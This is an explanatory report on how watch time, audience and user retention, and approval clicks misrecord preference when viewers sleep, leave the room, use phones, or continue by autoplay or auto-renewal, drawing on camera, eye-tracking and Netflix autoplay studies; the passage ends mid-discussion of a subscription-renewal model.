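# What watch time, retention and approval measure when audiences are not paying attention

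## What watch time, retention and approval are meant to measure

Streaming services, social platforms and AI developers log what people do with their products and treat those records as evidence of what people like. A video service logs how many minutes of a film a device played, and an AI company logs which answers got a thumbs-up. A logged action or duration used this way is an *engagement signal*. Clicks and return visits are other examples. Companies use these signals to train recommender systems (the software that picks which item a person sees next) and some chatbots and coding assistants.

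*Watch time* is the minutes of playback that a service logs, whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose someone starts a drama series on a television at ten in the evening and falls asleep at twenty past. The service has *autoplay*, a default that starts the next item unless the user stops it, so episodes play until three in the morning. The service logs six complete 50-minute episodes, or five hours of watch time, but the person saw only twenty minutes of one. Netflix has joked about this situation. *Netflix Made Socks That Pause Your Show When You Fall Asleep* (Huddleston, 2015) reported that the company had published instructions for knitting socks and wiring them with a motion sensor, so that nobody would "wake up two seasons later wondering what happened". What can those five hours show about what the sleeper values?

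### Implicit and explicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is an opinion that a person states, such as a rating or a survey answer. *Implicit feedback* is evidence of preference that a system infers from behaviour. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off between them. Ratings are clear but scarce, because most users don't take the extra step of giving them. Behavioural data such as clicks and plays is abundant, but it is hard to interpret because a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift.

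Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), built a recommender for television shows from viewing logs alone, because they had no way to ask the viewers anything. The logs could not identify dislikes, because a person who never watched a show might hate it, not know it existed, or have been out that evening. Viewing time also differs from a rating. Five stars express more liking than three, but a person will spend more hours on a series they quite like and watch weekly than on a favourite film they see once. Hu and colleagues therefore treated more viewing as stronger evidence that a person liked a show, not as evidence that they liked it more. They also warned that a log can show a television tuned to a channel when "the viewer might be asleep".

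*Approval signals* are any thumbs-up, vote, acceptance or permission that a system counts as a positive judgement. Some are explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a film, while others are closer to implicit feedback. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code, or clicks "allow" so that an AI agent can run a command, mostly wants to get on with the work. A developer who treats that click as a judgement of quality is making an inference, much as they would from minutes played.

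### From a play to the next recommendation

When the sleeper's fourth episode starts at half past midnight, the player sends an event to the service, and it sends more as the episode runs and ends. *Netflix's Viewing Data* (Netflix, 2015) explained that the company's systems create a "view" each time a member starts a film or episode, and then gather the events that describe it. The Samsung smart television logs in *Ocean4Rec* (2026) contain clicks, visits to a title's detail page, visits through direct links, and watch events. All of these records come from a device or an app rather than from observing a person.

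Companies also decide what counts as an event, and they sometimes change the definition. According to *What are 'Engaged' Views on YouTube?* (YouTube, 2026), since 24 August 2026 YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when the video plays because a pointer is resting on its thumbnail. YouTube kept the older, stricter count as the "engaged view", which requires a click or some further seconds of play, and left its recommendations and most of its analytics unchanged. An episode that autoplay starts beside a sleeping person would count as both a view and an engaged view. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, the company wants its counts to come from humans, not programs, and discards "low-quality playbacks" such as one video streaming in several windows. The episode would probably pass these checks too, because it is playing on a single television with a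 human in front of it.

Next, the service turns the stored record into a *training label*, the value that a learning system is trained to predict. Hu and colleagues recorded 0.7 for someone who watched 70% of a show and 2 for someone who watched it twice, then counted any number above zero as a sign that the person liked the show. That rule counts the sleeper as liking all six episodes. The practice has lasted. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) describes earlier work as assuming by default that any recorded interaction means interest. Other labels are possible. *Ocean4Rec* tested its recommendations against later clicks and link visits, which a night of unattended play would not produce.

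A model trained on the labels then gives each candidate video a *ranking score*, and the videos with the best scores go on the screen. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a version of this step in which the score was expected watch time. Their ranking model used weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds that a person will click. If the service shows a video $N$ times and gets $k$ clicks, the odds are $k/(N-k)$. Weighting every click by the minutes $T_i$ that followed it changes the odds to

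$$\frac{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_k}{N-k},$$

which comes close to the average minutes watched per showing as long as clicks are rare. Now put a sleeper into the sum. Suppose 100 showings lead to four clicks, and each of the four people watches for five minutes. The score is 20/96, or about 0.21. If one of the four dozes off after those five minutes and the video runs for another 85, the score rises to 105/96, or about 1.09. One sleeper has multiplied it by five. In a large audience a single case like this would vanish, but a habit that many viewers share would not.

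The record can also be used a second time, as part of the history from which a system predicts the person's next choice. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a recommender in production at YouTube that is built on a large language model. Its training data include watch histories that list a video with its channel name, the share of it played, the watch time, and the hours since the last viewing. The model learns to predict the next video in such histories. The video it picks may start playing when nobody is in the room, and that play is logged too.

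YouTube weighs watch time differently across devices. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that a YouTube director named Beaupré said time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may carry more information on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. This is partly sensible, but it gives more weight to minutes on the television, where the viewer in this example is asleep.

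### Training on a reward

A *reward* is a number that scores what a system did. Training adjusts the system's internal settings to make choices with high rewards more likely and choices with low rewards less likely. This works the same way whether or not the number is a good measure of anything.

*PLUM* offers a simple case. For each click in the logs, the training objective includes the term

$$-r \cdot \log P(\text{clicked video}),$$

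where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the video the person clicked and $r$ is the reward for that click. Training makes the sum of these terms as small as possible, which means raising $P$. A click with a reward of 2 pulls twice as hard as a click with a reward of 1. (To save computing, He and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing training examples according to their reward and then counting the chosen ones equally.) They call the reward "handcrafted": engineers decide which clicks deserve a high one. In *reinforcement learning* the system makes choices of its own, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well.

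This report uses *observed reward* for the score a learning system receives and *true reward* for the score it would receive if the measurement were right. Only the observed reward is available during training. If the reward is meant to measure minutes of attentive viewing, the sleeper's night has an observed reward of 300 and a true reward of 20.

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write down a rule for the reward. Developers instead collect human judgements, for example by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. They then use its output as the reward when training another model. This lets a limited number of human judgements, including careless ones, influence training on a far larger number of answers that no human has read. Recommenders use the technique too. He and colleagues cite OneRec, which generates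 video recommendations and improves them by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

### Why services moved from clicks to minutes

Until 2012 YouTube's search and suggestion features favoured videos that attracted views, which gave uploaders a reason to use misleading titles and thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the company's recommender, gave an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on the YouTube blog. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on several promising thumbnails and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. If clicks are the measure, each of these videos counts as a success. Watch time distinguishes them from the real highlights, because the fan watches the talk for a few seconds and the tennis for twenty minutes.

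In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor watch time, and it explained why that September in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (YouTube, 2012). It then extended the change to search (*YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*). Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman said the purpose was to reduce clickbait, but critics inside and outside the company said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos instead.

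YouTube wrote in the September post that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The change rests on this idea, which assumes both that minutes played are minutes watched and that minutes watched reflect happiness. In his post, Goodrow acknowledged a problem with the second assumption ("not all watchtime is equal") and described the viewer surveys that YouTube added in response. The first assumption got less scrutiny, but it fails when the viewer falls asleep, because watch time, unlike clicks, keeps accumulating without anyone awake and near the device.

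YouTube also favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever came next. A video playing when someone falls asleep can therefore earn credit for the hours of viewing that follow. The company reported good early results, "less clicking, more watching", but more watching was the target, so the result could not test whether viewers were happier. The company also mentioned in the post that longer viewing brings more revenue, so watch time was a business goal as well as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly.

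### Two kinds of retention

*Audience retention* is the share of an item's viewers still playing it at each moment. *User retention* is the share of users who return to a service, or keep paying for it, after a given period. People in the industry shorten both to "retention", but one can rise while the other falls.

YouTube shows uploaders audience retention as a line that starts high and usually sinks. YouTube's *Measure key moments for audience retention* explains that a flat stretch means viewers are watching that part from start to finish, and a gradual decline means they are losing interest. Both readings assume that bored viewers leave, but a viewer who is asleep stays and helps keep the line flat, even during a dull scene.

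User retention requires a little more of the viewer than watch time does. A viewer who fell asleep during a series counts as a returning visitor only if they come back the next evening. Whether they do depends partly on things retention doesn't measure, such as how annoying it is to find the series five episodes ahead. Subscription renewal is a weaker test, because a subscription usually renews unless the customer cancels.

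### Five conditions that leave similar records

Sleep is the clearest case, but not the only one. Chang, Montazer and colleagues at Google and YouTube write in *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) that the same behaviour can come from genuine enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention. They use "measurement gap" for the difference between what a recommender observes and the preference it is meant to measure. Five conditions matter for this report.

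| Condition | Example | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep | The series runs on until three | Complete episodes |
| Absent | Someone leaves the house with the television on | Complete episodes |
| Dividing attention | A talk show plays during the cooking | Complete episodes |
| Continuing by default | The next episode starts and nobody objects | Complete episodes |
| Approving by habit | A fan likes every upload by a favourite star | A thumbs-up |

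*Unattended play* means playback during the first three. Dividing attention is the least clear-cut of them, since a person may follow half of a programme and be glad of it, and some people choose audio because it can run in the background. Someone who continues by default may be watching closely but has not chosen to continue. Hu and colleagues had already noticed viewers who watched a show only because it followed another on the same channel.

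Habitual approval is different because the person does act. Bergen and Shaw reported that loyal viewers typically click "like" and give glowing survey answers, particularly for stars. Goodrow described people who share every video they watch, including ones they rate at one or two stars, and said that YouTube's system learns to discount their shares. A remedy for one condition may do nothing for another, since a motion sensor in a sock would detect that a viewer was asleep but not that a fan was approving out of habit.

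The mix of conditions also depends on interface design. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns developers that even small changes to an interface can noticeably alter the amount and type of implicit feedback. For example, a service that turns on autoplay may record a jump in interest even though viewers' tastes have not changed.

### Three meanings of value

Even a perfect record of attention would not show what that attention is worth. "Value" has at least three meanings in this debate, which this report keeps separate. *Momentary want* is what a person wants right now. *Reflective endorsement* is what they approve of after thinking it over. *Benefit* is what does them good, whatever they think of it.

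Goodrow's post gives examples where what viewers want, what they endorse and what is good for them differ. He recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. He wanted the videos at the time but did not endorse the choice later. He also says that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend them. In this case the viewer both wants and endorses the video, and YouTube overrules them, partly for their own sake and partly for society's.

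Companies and researchers switch between these meanings, often without saying so. In *YouTube's Recommendation System*, a help page for uploaders, YouTube gives its algorithm two goals: to find videos that each viewer wants to watch, which is momentary want, and to maximise long-term satisfaction, which is closer to endorsement. The same page describes a viewer's watch history as "content they've enjoyed", though viewers enjoy only some of what they watch. Chang and colleagues define "value" more carefully, as the hidden quantity that engagement signals imperfectly measure for one person and one video, and state explicitly that they do not mean long-term value to the user.

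The sleeper chose the series and stayed awake for twenty minutes of it, which is fair evidence of momentary want. The other 280 minutes in the log show only that the television was on. The choice and the twenty minutes are weak evidence of endorsement, which the person could report the next morning if asked. Benefit depends on things the log doesn't record, such as whether the noise helped or disturbed the person's sleep.

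## How much recorded viewing has no one watching

A playback log doesn't record whether anyone was in the room or watching. To measure how much playback nobody saw, researchers have to film the viewers as well as track the television. Few studies do this because it is expensive and intrusive. Their results vary widely because they use different measures. In one group of homes, the room was empty for about 15% of the time the television was on. In another, the average viewer looked at the screen for about 8% of the advertising that played.

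### Cameras in family homes

In *Television viewing at home* (1986), Anderson and colleagues placed automatic time-lapse video equipment in the homes of 99 families with young children for ten days. The families had 460 members, aged from infancy to 62. The researchers sampled moments from 4,672 hours of recordings and found no viewer in the room for 14.7% of the time the television was on.

People who were in the room often looked elsewhere. The share of time they spent looking at the screen rose steeply through the preschool years, levelled off at about 70% at school age, and declined in adulthood, so an hour of an adult's viewing contained less looking than an hour of a ten-year-old's. Time spent with television did not change with age. Anderson and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how long people spent with television and how much of that time they spent looking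 at it. A person's total hours in a viewing log therefore give little indication of how attentively they watched.

The 14.7% may not apply to households without small children, because small children give adults many reasons to leave the room. It also may not apply to streaming, because a broadcast channel in 1986 kept playing after viewers left, whereas a streaming service without autoplay stops at the end of the episode.

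*Viewing the Viewers* (Schmitt, Woolf and Anderson, 2003) used ten days of home recordings of 50 people (adults and children aged 2, 5, 8 and 12). For 46% of their time with television, they were doing something else, either instead of looking at the screen or while looking at it. This figure includes people who ate dinner while watching the news, for example, so it does not measure missed viewing. Talking and other social contact were the most common activities in every age group, followed by playing and eating for children and reading for adults. People did these things most during material that drew less visual attention, especially advertisements.

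### Tuning, presence and attention

Much of the later evidence comes from TVision, a company that pays households in the United States to keep a camera and a microphone on their main television. McGranaghan, Liaukonyte and Wilbur (2022), in *How Viewer Tuning, Presence, and Attention Respond to Ad Content*, analysed its records of 3,659 viewers in 1,155 households between July 2016 and June 2017. They separated three measures:

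- *Tuning* means that the television is playing a particular channel. TVision establishes this by matching the sound in the room to a database of known programmes.
- *Presence* means that a particular viewer is in the room. Software looks for heads, shoulders and arms in the camera image and matches each face to a member of the household.
- *Attention* means that the viewer's eyes are open and on the screen. The software infers this from the eyes and the angle of the head.

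Of these three measures, watch time is closest to tuning.

McGranaghan and colleagues studied about four million exposures to ads on the four main US broadcast networks. They included a commercial break in a viewer's record only if the viewer was in the room for at least two seconds of the first ad. Every ad in that break that played for at least two seconds counted as an "opportunity to see", and it also counted as an "exposure" if the viewer was in the room for at least two seconds of it. Someone who walks out halfway through the second of seven ads and doesn't come back during the break has had seven opportunities and two exposures. The averages per viewer were as follows:

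| Share of advertising seconds | All opportunities to see | Exposures only |
|---|---|---|
| Television tuned to the ad | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Viewer present | 54.6% | 85.3% |
| Viewer attentive | 7.7% | 11.7% |

The televisions stayed on the same channel almost the whole time, while viewers went in and out of the room. During the ads, people left the room three to four times as often as they changed the channel, but a tuning record would show only the channel changes.

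In 29.8% of the opportunities to see, the viewer was absent for the whole ad or all but a moment of it. McGranaghan and colleagues write that 30% of TV ads "play to empty rooms", but their data do not quite support that wording. Each observation pairs one viewer with one ad, so another member of the household may have been in the room, and the share of ads that played to empty rooms could be lower. The share could also be higher, because they excluded every break that began while the viewer was out of the room, including those on a television left on all afternoon in an empty house.

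Viewers with similar tuning records behaved differently. Among those whose televisions stayed tuned for 95% of the advertising, average presence ranged from 75% to 94%. Among those who were present for 85% of it, attention ranged from 1% to about 22%. Viewers' individual identities explained 53 times as much of the variation in attention as their age and gender did, though part of that gap is automatic, because thousands of identities can fit the data more closely than a few demographic groups can. The type of product in the ad explained almost none of the variation. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest that ingrained habit may matter more than what is on the screen. If so, averaging more data from the same person will not remove the error, because someone who habitually ignores the screen will keep ignoring it.

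These percentages should not be applied to programmes, because ads interrupt what people sat down to watch and many viewers use them to fetch a drink. Google's *The battle for attention in your living room* describes a Swedish study with the eye-tracking company Tobii, in which viewers looked at the television about two-thirds of the time overall but only about half the time during ads.

Where people look is also an imperfect measure of their attention. McGranaghan and colleagues point out that a person may follow the sound of an ad while looking away, or stare at the screen while thinking about something else. This matters even more for talk shows, music and news, which people can follow by ear.

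Software also makes mistakes about where people are looking. Vadathya, Musaad and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective System for Quantitative Assessment of Television Viewing Among Children*, tested a camera system on 21 families, mostly in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Its estimates of total viewing time were reasonable, but when it classified a child as not looking at the television, human coders agreed only 55% of the time. TVision uses a different system, so its error rate may be higher or lower, but this result is a reason to treat a figure like 7.7% as approximate.

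### Whether attention predicts what people do next

McGranaghan and colleagues also tested whether the camera measures could predict something viewers did afterwards. They looked up minute-by-minute Google searches for the brands in all 180 national ads from two American football playoff games on 22 January 2017. They calculated each ad's "search lift" by subtracting searches in the two minutes before the ad from searches in the minute of the ad and the minute after it.

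Total tuning, which included people who had left the room, did not reliably predict search lift, but tuning among viewers exposed to the ad did. Presence and attention also predicted search lift, and attention explained the most variation. Attention remained a significant predictor after the researchers adjusted for the quarter-hour in which each ad ran. This adjustment matters because a tense stretch of the game could affect both viewing and searching.

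This is useful evidence that the cameras capture something a playback record misses. The test was small, though, and the measures overlap heavily, with the weakest correlation between any two at 0.83. A search also shows that an ad made someone curious about a brand, but not that they valued what they saw.

### Playback with the television off

A streaming service sometimes logs playback when the screen is off. GroupM, an advertising buyer now called WPP Media, studied this with iSpot, which measures television ads. They checked hundreds of millions of streamed ads from the first half of 2021 against data from 20 million smart televisions, which can identify what is on their screens. WPP Media's *Uniting the advertising industry to create new standards in streaming viewability* (2022) reported that 8% to 10% of the ads had played while the television was off.

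Streaming can continue after the television is switched off. Many people stream through a stick, dongle or games console plugged into the television's HDMI port. According to VideoWeek, when they switch off the television, it may not signal this to the device. The device then keeps streaming, and autoplay can start more episodes. An app built into the television doesn't have this problem, because switching off the set also stops the app.

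The difference between built-in apps and external devices also reconciles two figures from the study that are easy to confuse. For external devices alone, 17% of ads played with the television off. For built-in apps, which accounted for about half of streaming on televisions, the share was close to zero. If ads divide between the two in the same way as viewing, the overall share is

$$0.5 \times 17\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 8.5\%,$$

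which falls within the reported 8% to 10%. The rate for individual publishers ranged from 2.5% to 15%, depending on the combination of television, device and app. Two equally popular shows could therefore collect different amounts of phantom viewing because their audiences own different equipment.

The study counted ads, but the programmes around them were presumably playing too, and a service that logs the ads will usually log the programmes. The number of minutes this adds to watch time is unknown. The data came from one television manufacturer and covered only ads bought through automated systems. The results also suited the companies that published them, since GroupM's clients pay for ads and iSpot was developing a product to detect the problem. But Disney, NBCUniversal, Paramount and other companies that sell ads agreed to work on a solution, although stricter counting could cost them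 money.

The TVision data leave out playback that continues while the television is off, because TVision identifies programmes by their sound. This playback is therefore additional to playback in empty rooms, but the percentages can't be added together because they describe different years, services and units.

### Phones and other second screens

Viewers who stay in the room may be watching something else. In September 2026 the research firm Omdia announced that nearly three in four US television viewers regularly use their phones for other media while watching. *Three in Four US TV Viewers Use Smartphones While Watching TV* (Winslow, 2026) reported that between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 56% among viewers aged 55 to 64, and from 62% to 73% among those aged 45 to 54. Much of this phone use is also video. In Omdia's *More Than Half of 45–54 Year Olds Now Watch Mobile Video*,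 52% of viewers aged 45 to 54 said in November 2025 that they watched clips on their phones while watching television, up from 39% three years earlier.

These figures measure how many people have a habit, not how many minutes they miss. Someone who checks one message an evening and someone who scrolls throughout a film might both say yes. The figures are also self-reported, and self-reports can be inaccurate. Vadathya and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which parents' general estimates of their children's viewing correlated weakly with video recordings (0.27), while diaries correlated much more strongly (0.67 to 0.86).

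Eye tracking gives a better idea of how many minutes go unwatched. In the Swedish study, Google and Tobii sent eye-tracking glasses to 34 people, who wore them at home for a week and recorded 537 hours of television. Participants looked at other devices, mostly laptops and phones, for just over a quarter of the time the television was on. They spent a little under a tenth of it on chores, childcare and other activities away from any screen. One father watched a show on his laptop while his television was running and his son watched YouTube on a tablet. Most participants were under 30, and the researchers recruited people comfortable with media technology, so older viewers probably looked at their phones less at the time.

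In a more recent New Zealand study, *From dusk to dawn* (Brosnan, Meredith-Jones and colleagues, 2025), 83 adolescents aged 11 to 14 wore a video camera on the chest in the evening and had an infrared camera in their bedroom. They used several devices at once on 48% of the 344 nights, typically for about 19 minutes in the two hours before bed. The chest camera pointed outwards and often could not show whether the wearer was looking at the television, so the researchers made the same assumption as a streaming service and coded any visible television that was on as "watching". They acknowledge that this may overstate viewing.

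Some viewers intend to pay only partial attention. *Brits spend 11 hours a day consuming media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reported an Ampere Analysis survey in which a third of YouTube users said they use it when they "want something on in the background".

### Streaming and the choice of threshold

TVision now has cameras in 5,000 US homes and covers streaming apps as well as broadcast channels. Its *State of Streaming* (2026) compares attention on YouTube with attention on seven subscription services, including Netflix, Disney+ and Hulu, during the second half of 2025. In prime time, the "attention to duration ratio", weighted by session length, was 26.2% for the subscription services and 17.6% for YouTube. People therefore seem to spend more of each logged hour looking at the screen on the subscription services than on YouTube.

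The comparison is more reliable than the levels themselves. The report's list of metrics doesn't define the ratio. Its name suggests the share of a session that viewers spend looking at the screen, but MediaPost's *TVision Finds Premium Streamers Generate More 'Attention' Vs. YouTube* described the same numbers as the share of ads that viewers looked at for at least two seconds. Other TVision figures are much higher. PPC Land's *TVision finds streaming attention differs by content type and release strategy* reported attention of 63% for programmes with a mature rating and 51% for those aimed at young children.

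The choice of threshold can produce large differences by itself. TVision counts an ad as having attention if a person looks at it for two seconds or more. Between 48% and 60% of ads met that test in the first half of 2025, depending on their place in the break and on whether they were streamed or broadcast. McGranaghan and colleagues used the same company's cameras but reported attention of about 12%, even for viewers in the room, because they averaged over every second. A person who looks at a 30-second ad for three seconds passes TVision's test but is attentive for only 10% of the ad.

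The choice of measure also has commercial consequences. A representative of VAB, a television advertising trade body, wrote the introduction to TVision's report, which favours subscription services over YouTube. Google, which owns YouTube, found in its own study that viewers looked at YouTube ads for two-thirds of the time and television ads for half. Both results may be accurate, since the studies differ in country, period, devices and method. But each result favours the side that helped to present it, and independent measurements of streaming are scarce.

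### Why the share played to sleepers is unknown

None of these studies measured how much playback continues after the viewer has fallen asleep. The TVision system comes closest. It assumes that a panellist is asleep if their head stays in the same position for too long, according to *Collecting naturalistic attention data at scale*, an account of how TVision and the eye-tracking company Lumen gather data. But a viewer absorbed in a film may also sit still. Neither TVision's streaming report nor the paper by McGranaghan and colleagues gives a figure for sleep.

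Differences by time of day don't show how much recorded viewing has no one watching, either. In TVision's report, the attention ratio fell from 26.2% in prime time to 19.6% overnight for subscription services, and from 17.6% to 15.2% for YouTube. Sleeping viewers could explain that drop, but the ratios were lowest in the early morning (16.4% and 13.6%), when many people are presumably getting dressed and making breakfast.

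*Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (Bishay, Page and colleagues, 2025) describes a webcam system that detects signs of drowsiness (yawning and prolonged eye closure), speech, eyes turned away from the screen, and the absence of any face. The researchers tested it on 520 recordings of people who had agreed to watch ads on their own computers and phones. Those ads last from a few seconds to a few minutes, so the tests cannot show how often people fall asleep while watching several episodes of a drama.

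Brosnan and colleagues used bedroom cameras in New Zealand to identify when each adolescent put everything down and tried to sleep, and found some screen use after that moment on 16% of nights. Of the common activities, listening, mostly on phones, lasted longest, with a median of 26 minutes on the nights when it occurred. Some of that audio may have played after the listener fell asleep, but the analysis did not separate listeners who were awake from those who were asleep.

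The remaining evidence is self-reported. In AASM's *Sleep Prioritization Survey* (2023), commissioned by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, half of 2,005 US adults said they watch television when they have trouble falling asleep. Even the Cleveland Family Study, which brought its participants into a sleep laboratory, used a questionnaire to ask how often they fall asleep while watching television. The answers ranged from "never" to "always or almost always", according to NSRR's *TV*, an entry in a sleep research database. Such answers suggest that sleeping in front of a screen is common enough to matter, but they cannot show how many minutes people sleep through, because sleeping viewers cannot keep track of the time.

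## How default settings record inaction as choice

A single setting often determines whether a sleeping viewer adds hours to a log. When an episode ends on Netflix, a button for the next one appears in the corner of the screen. If autoplay is on, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes, so doing nothing adds another episode to the log. If autoplay is off, the session ends unless someone presses the button.

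Suppose 100 people reach the end of an episode. Forty would press a button to see the next one if they had to, 40 would press a button to stop, and 20 would press nothing in either case. With autoplay on, 60 people continue. With autoplay off, 40 do. If $A$ is the share who would act to continue and $n$ is the share who would not act at all, the difference between the two settings is

$$(A + n) - A = n.$$

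Turning autoplay off shows how many viewers do nothing when an episode ends, but not what they wanted. If 20 viewers do nothing, they might include someone asleep, someone answering the door, and a fan who wants another episode but can't reach the remote. A system that treats continuing as a sign of liking counts all 20 as fans when autoplay is on and misses the actual fan when it is off, so neither setting gives a neutral measurement.

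### The Netflix autoplay experiment

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (Schaffner et al., 2024) measured this difference in 76 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All watched Netflix at least three times a week, and none had ever turned autoplay off. The researchers randomly assigned 38 people to turn it off and 38 to leave it on, and used a browser extension to check that everyone complied. The setting applies to the whole account, so it also took effect on smart televisions, which 92% of the participants used.

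Each person took part for 10 to 17 days, and most finished within 12. Participants then requested their personal data from Netflix, as privacy laws allow, and gave the researchers their viewing histories. The six months before the experiment served as a baseline. Schaffner and colleagues divided it into overlapping stretches, each as long as the person's time in the study, to see how much each group's average normally varied. The researchers then compared how far the two groups had moved from their own baselines. They defined a session as a run of viewings less than ten minutes apart.

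| Measure | Average in the six-month baseline | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes less |
| Gap between items in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds more |
| Gap between sessions | About 18 hours | No clear change |

The 21 minutes are a difference between the groups, not a drop from baseline. Both groups watched more per day than in their baseline, perhaps because they knew that researchers were interested in their viewing, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. Session length is easier to interpret, because it stayed about the same in the group that kept autoplay and fell in the other. Ordinary variation would produce a gap this large about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). That figure is less certain than it looks, because the 164 baseline stretches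 per group overlap, and six months contains only about 16 that don't.

### Whether viewers wanted the lost minutes

Before the experiment, 95% of participants agreed that they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% agreed that they watched a reasonable amount. These answers suggest little unwanted viewing, but only 18.5% said they kept track of how many episodes they watched. Although every participant had autoplay on at the time, 62% disagreed that they liked to let content play automatically, so treating the setting as a preference would have been wrong for most of them. Netflix had put the switch only in the account settings of its browser version, and earlier research suggests that many users don't know it exists.

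Afterwards, before anyone had seen the results, about half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. Several of those going back to autoplay mentioned comfort, such as not having to move to find the remote. Another participant said, "I like putting things back like they were", which is a preference for the familiar setting more than for the extra episodes.

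One participant's answers show how hard the lost minutes are to classify. With autoplay off, this person would "often not play the next episode" when cleaning or busy around the house, so at least some of the lost playback would have been largely unwatched. They found it annoying when the next episode didn't start during a chore, but they also appreciated the silence and found it easier to keep track of their viewing. Other participants used Netflix as background noise while gaming or crocheting, and one played *Pup Academy* for a dog. Six people mentioned relaxing or falling asleep to Netflix when asked only whether they had anything else to share.

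Some of the 21 minutes were therefore probably unattended, but as Schaffner and colleagues acknowledge, Netflix's logs can't show how many. The survey questions covered autoplay and viewing habits in general, not particular episodes. A participant who said they watched a reasonable amount may still have slept through the last half-hour.

The sample also left out light users, people outside the United States, children, and anyone who had already turned autoplay off, who may be the people it bothered most. The viewing data came only from Netflix, so some of the lost minutes may have moved to YouTube. Two weeks is too short to show whether people get used to pressing the button.

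### How one programme passes its audience to the next

Broadcast television carried viewers from one programme to the next long before autoplay. *Micro-costs* (Esteves Sorenson and Perretti, 2012) used Italian television as a natural experiment, in which ordinary events vary what researchers want to study. Viewers had six channels, a remote control and years of practice. If they chose each programme on its merits, the audience for the evening news should not have depended much on what the channel had shown just before.

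According to ScienceBlog's *Television Viewers Procrastinate While Changing Channels*, more men watched the news when it followed a football match, and more women watched when it followed a programme such as a romantic series. Esteves Sorenson and Perretti estimated that a 10% rise in demand for one programme increased the audience for the next by 2% to 4%. If a match draws five million viewers instead of four million, that implies 5% to 10% more people watching the news afterwards, even if the news is no better.

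Channels might place strong programmes next to each other, which would produce a similar pattern without any inertia. Esteves Sorenson and Perretti report that their results hold after accounting for this. Earlier research in the United States had mostly attributed the pattern to advertisements for the next show, but Italian stations rarely used them. The researchers thought the data best fitted procrastination, in which viewers keep putting off the small effort of changing the channel. ScienceBlog reported that they also estimated the stations' profits would fall by 20% to 40% if they stopped scheduling programmes to benefit from this.

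A second case comes from Spain, where the channel Telecinco had to cancel the popular game show *Pasapalabra* in 2019 for legal reasons. The country's largest news broadcast aired directly after it. Richter estimates in *Lazily Informed* that the cancellation reduced that broadcast's audience by about 28%. The cancellation is useful evidence because it was not a response to changes in the news audience.

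Both cases make viewing a less reliable measure of interest in a particular programme, because part of the news audience had tuned in for the football or the game show. A recommender trained on such records could predict that football fans like the news when many of them just hadn't changed the channel. The effect may differ in size on streaming services, where autoplay usually continues the same series and viewers have far more to choose from than six channels.

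People who watch out of inertia may still be paying attention. Richter also found suggestive evidence linking the smaller news audience to lower turnout in Spain's national elections that year. If that link is real, some of the people who stayed for the news after the game show were paying attention to it, and it affected whether they voted. Their viewing was poor evidence that they wanted to watch the news, but it may have had some value to them or to others.

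### Subscriptions that renew automatically

Automatic renewal counts a subscriber who does nothing as retained, much as autoplay counts a viewer who does nothing as watching the next episode. This affects AI systems as well as accounting, because some companies use retention as a long-term target for these systems, on the theory that people only stay with a service they value.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines what happens when automatic renewal is interrupted. When a bank replaces an expired or missing payment card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each subscription service. That month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. The date of the replacement has little to do with whether the customer still likes the service.

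The researchers used records from a large US payment card network from August 2017 to December 2021. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers, whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. Subscribers' grocery spending returned to its earlier level, so they had not simply abandoned their cards.

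To turn this drop into an estimate of revenue, Einav and colleagues modelled how a subscriber's opinion of a service changes. Let $v_t$ be what the service is worth to the person in month $t$, minus its price. It changes according to

$$v_t = \rho v_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\rho$ describes how much of last month's value carries over and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change. An attentive subscriber cancels as soon as $v_t$ falls below zero. In the model, though, a subscriber considers the question in an ordinary month only with probability $\lambda$. People who no longer think the service is worth the money therefore build up on the books, until a new card makes them decide. The more of them leave at that point, compared with ordinary months, the lower $\lambda$ must be.

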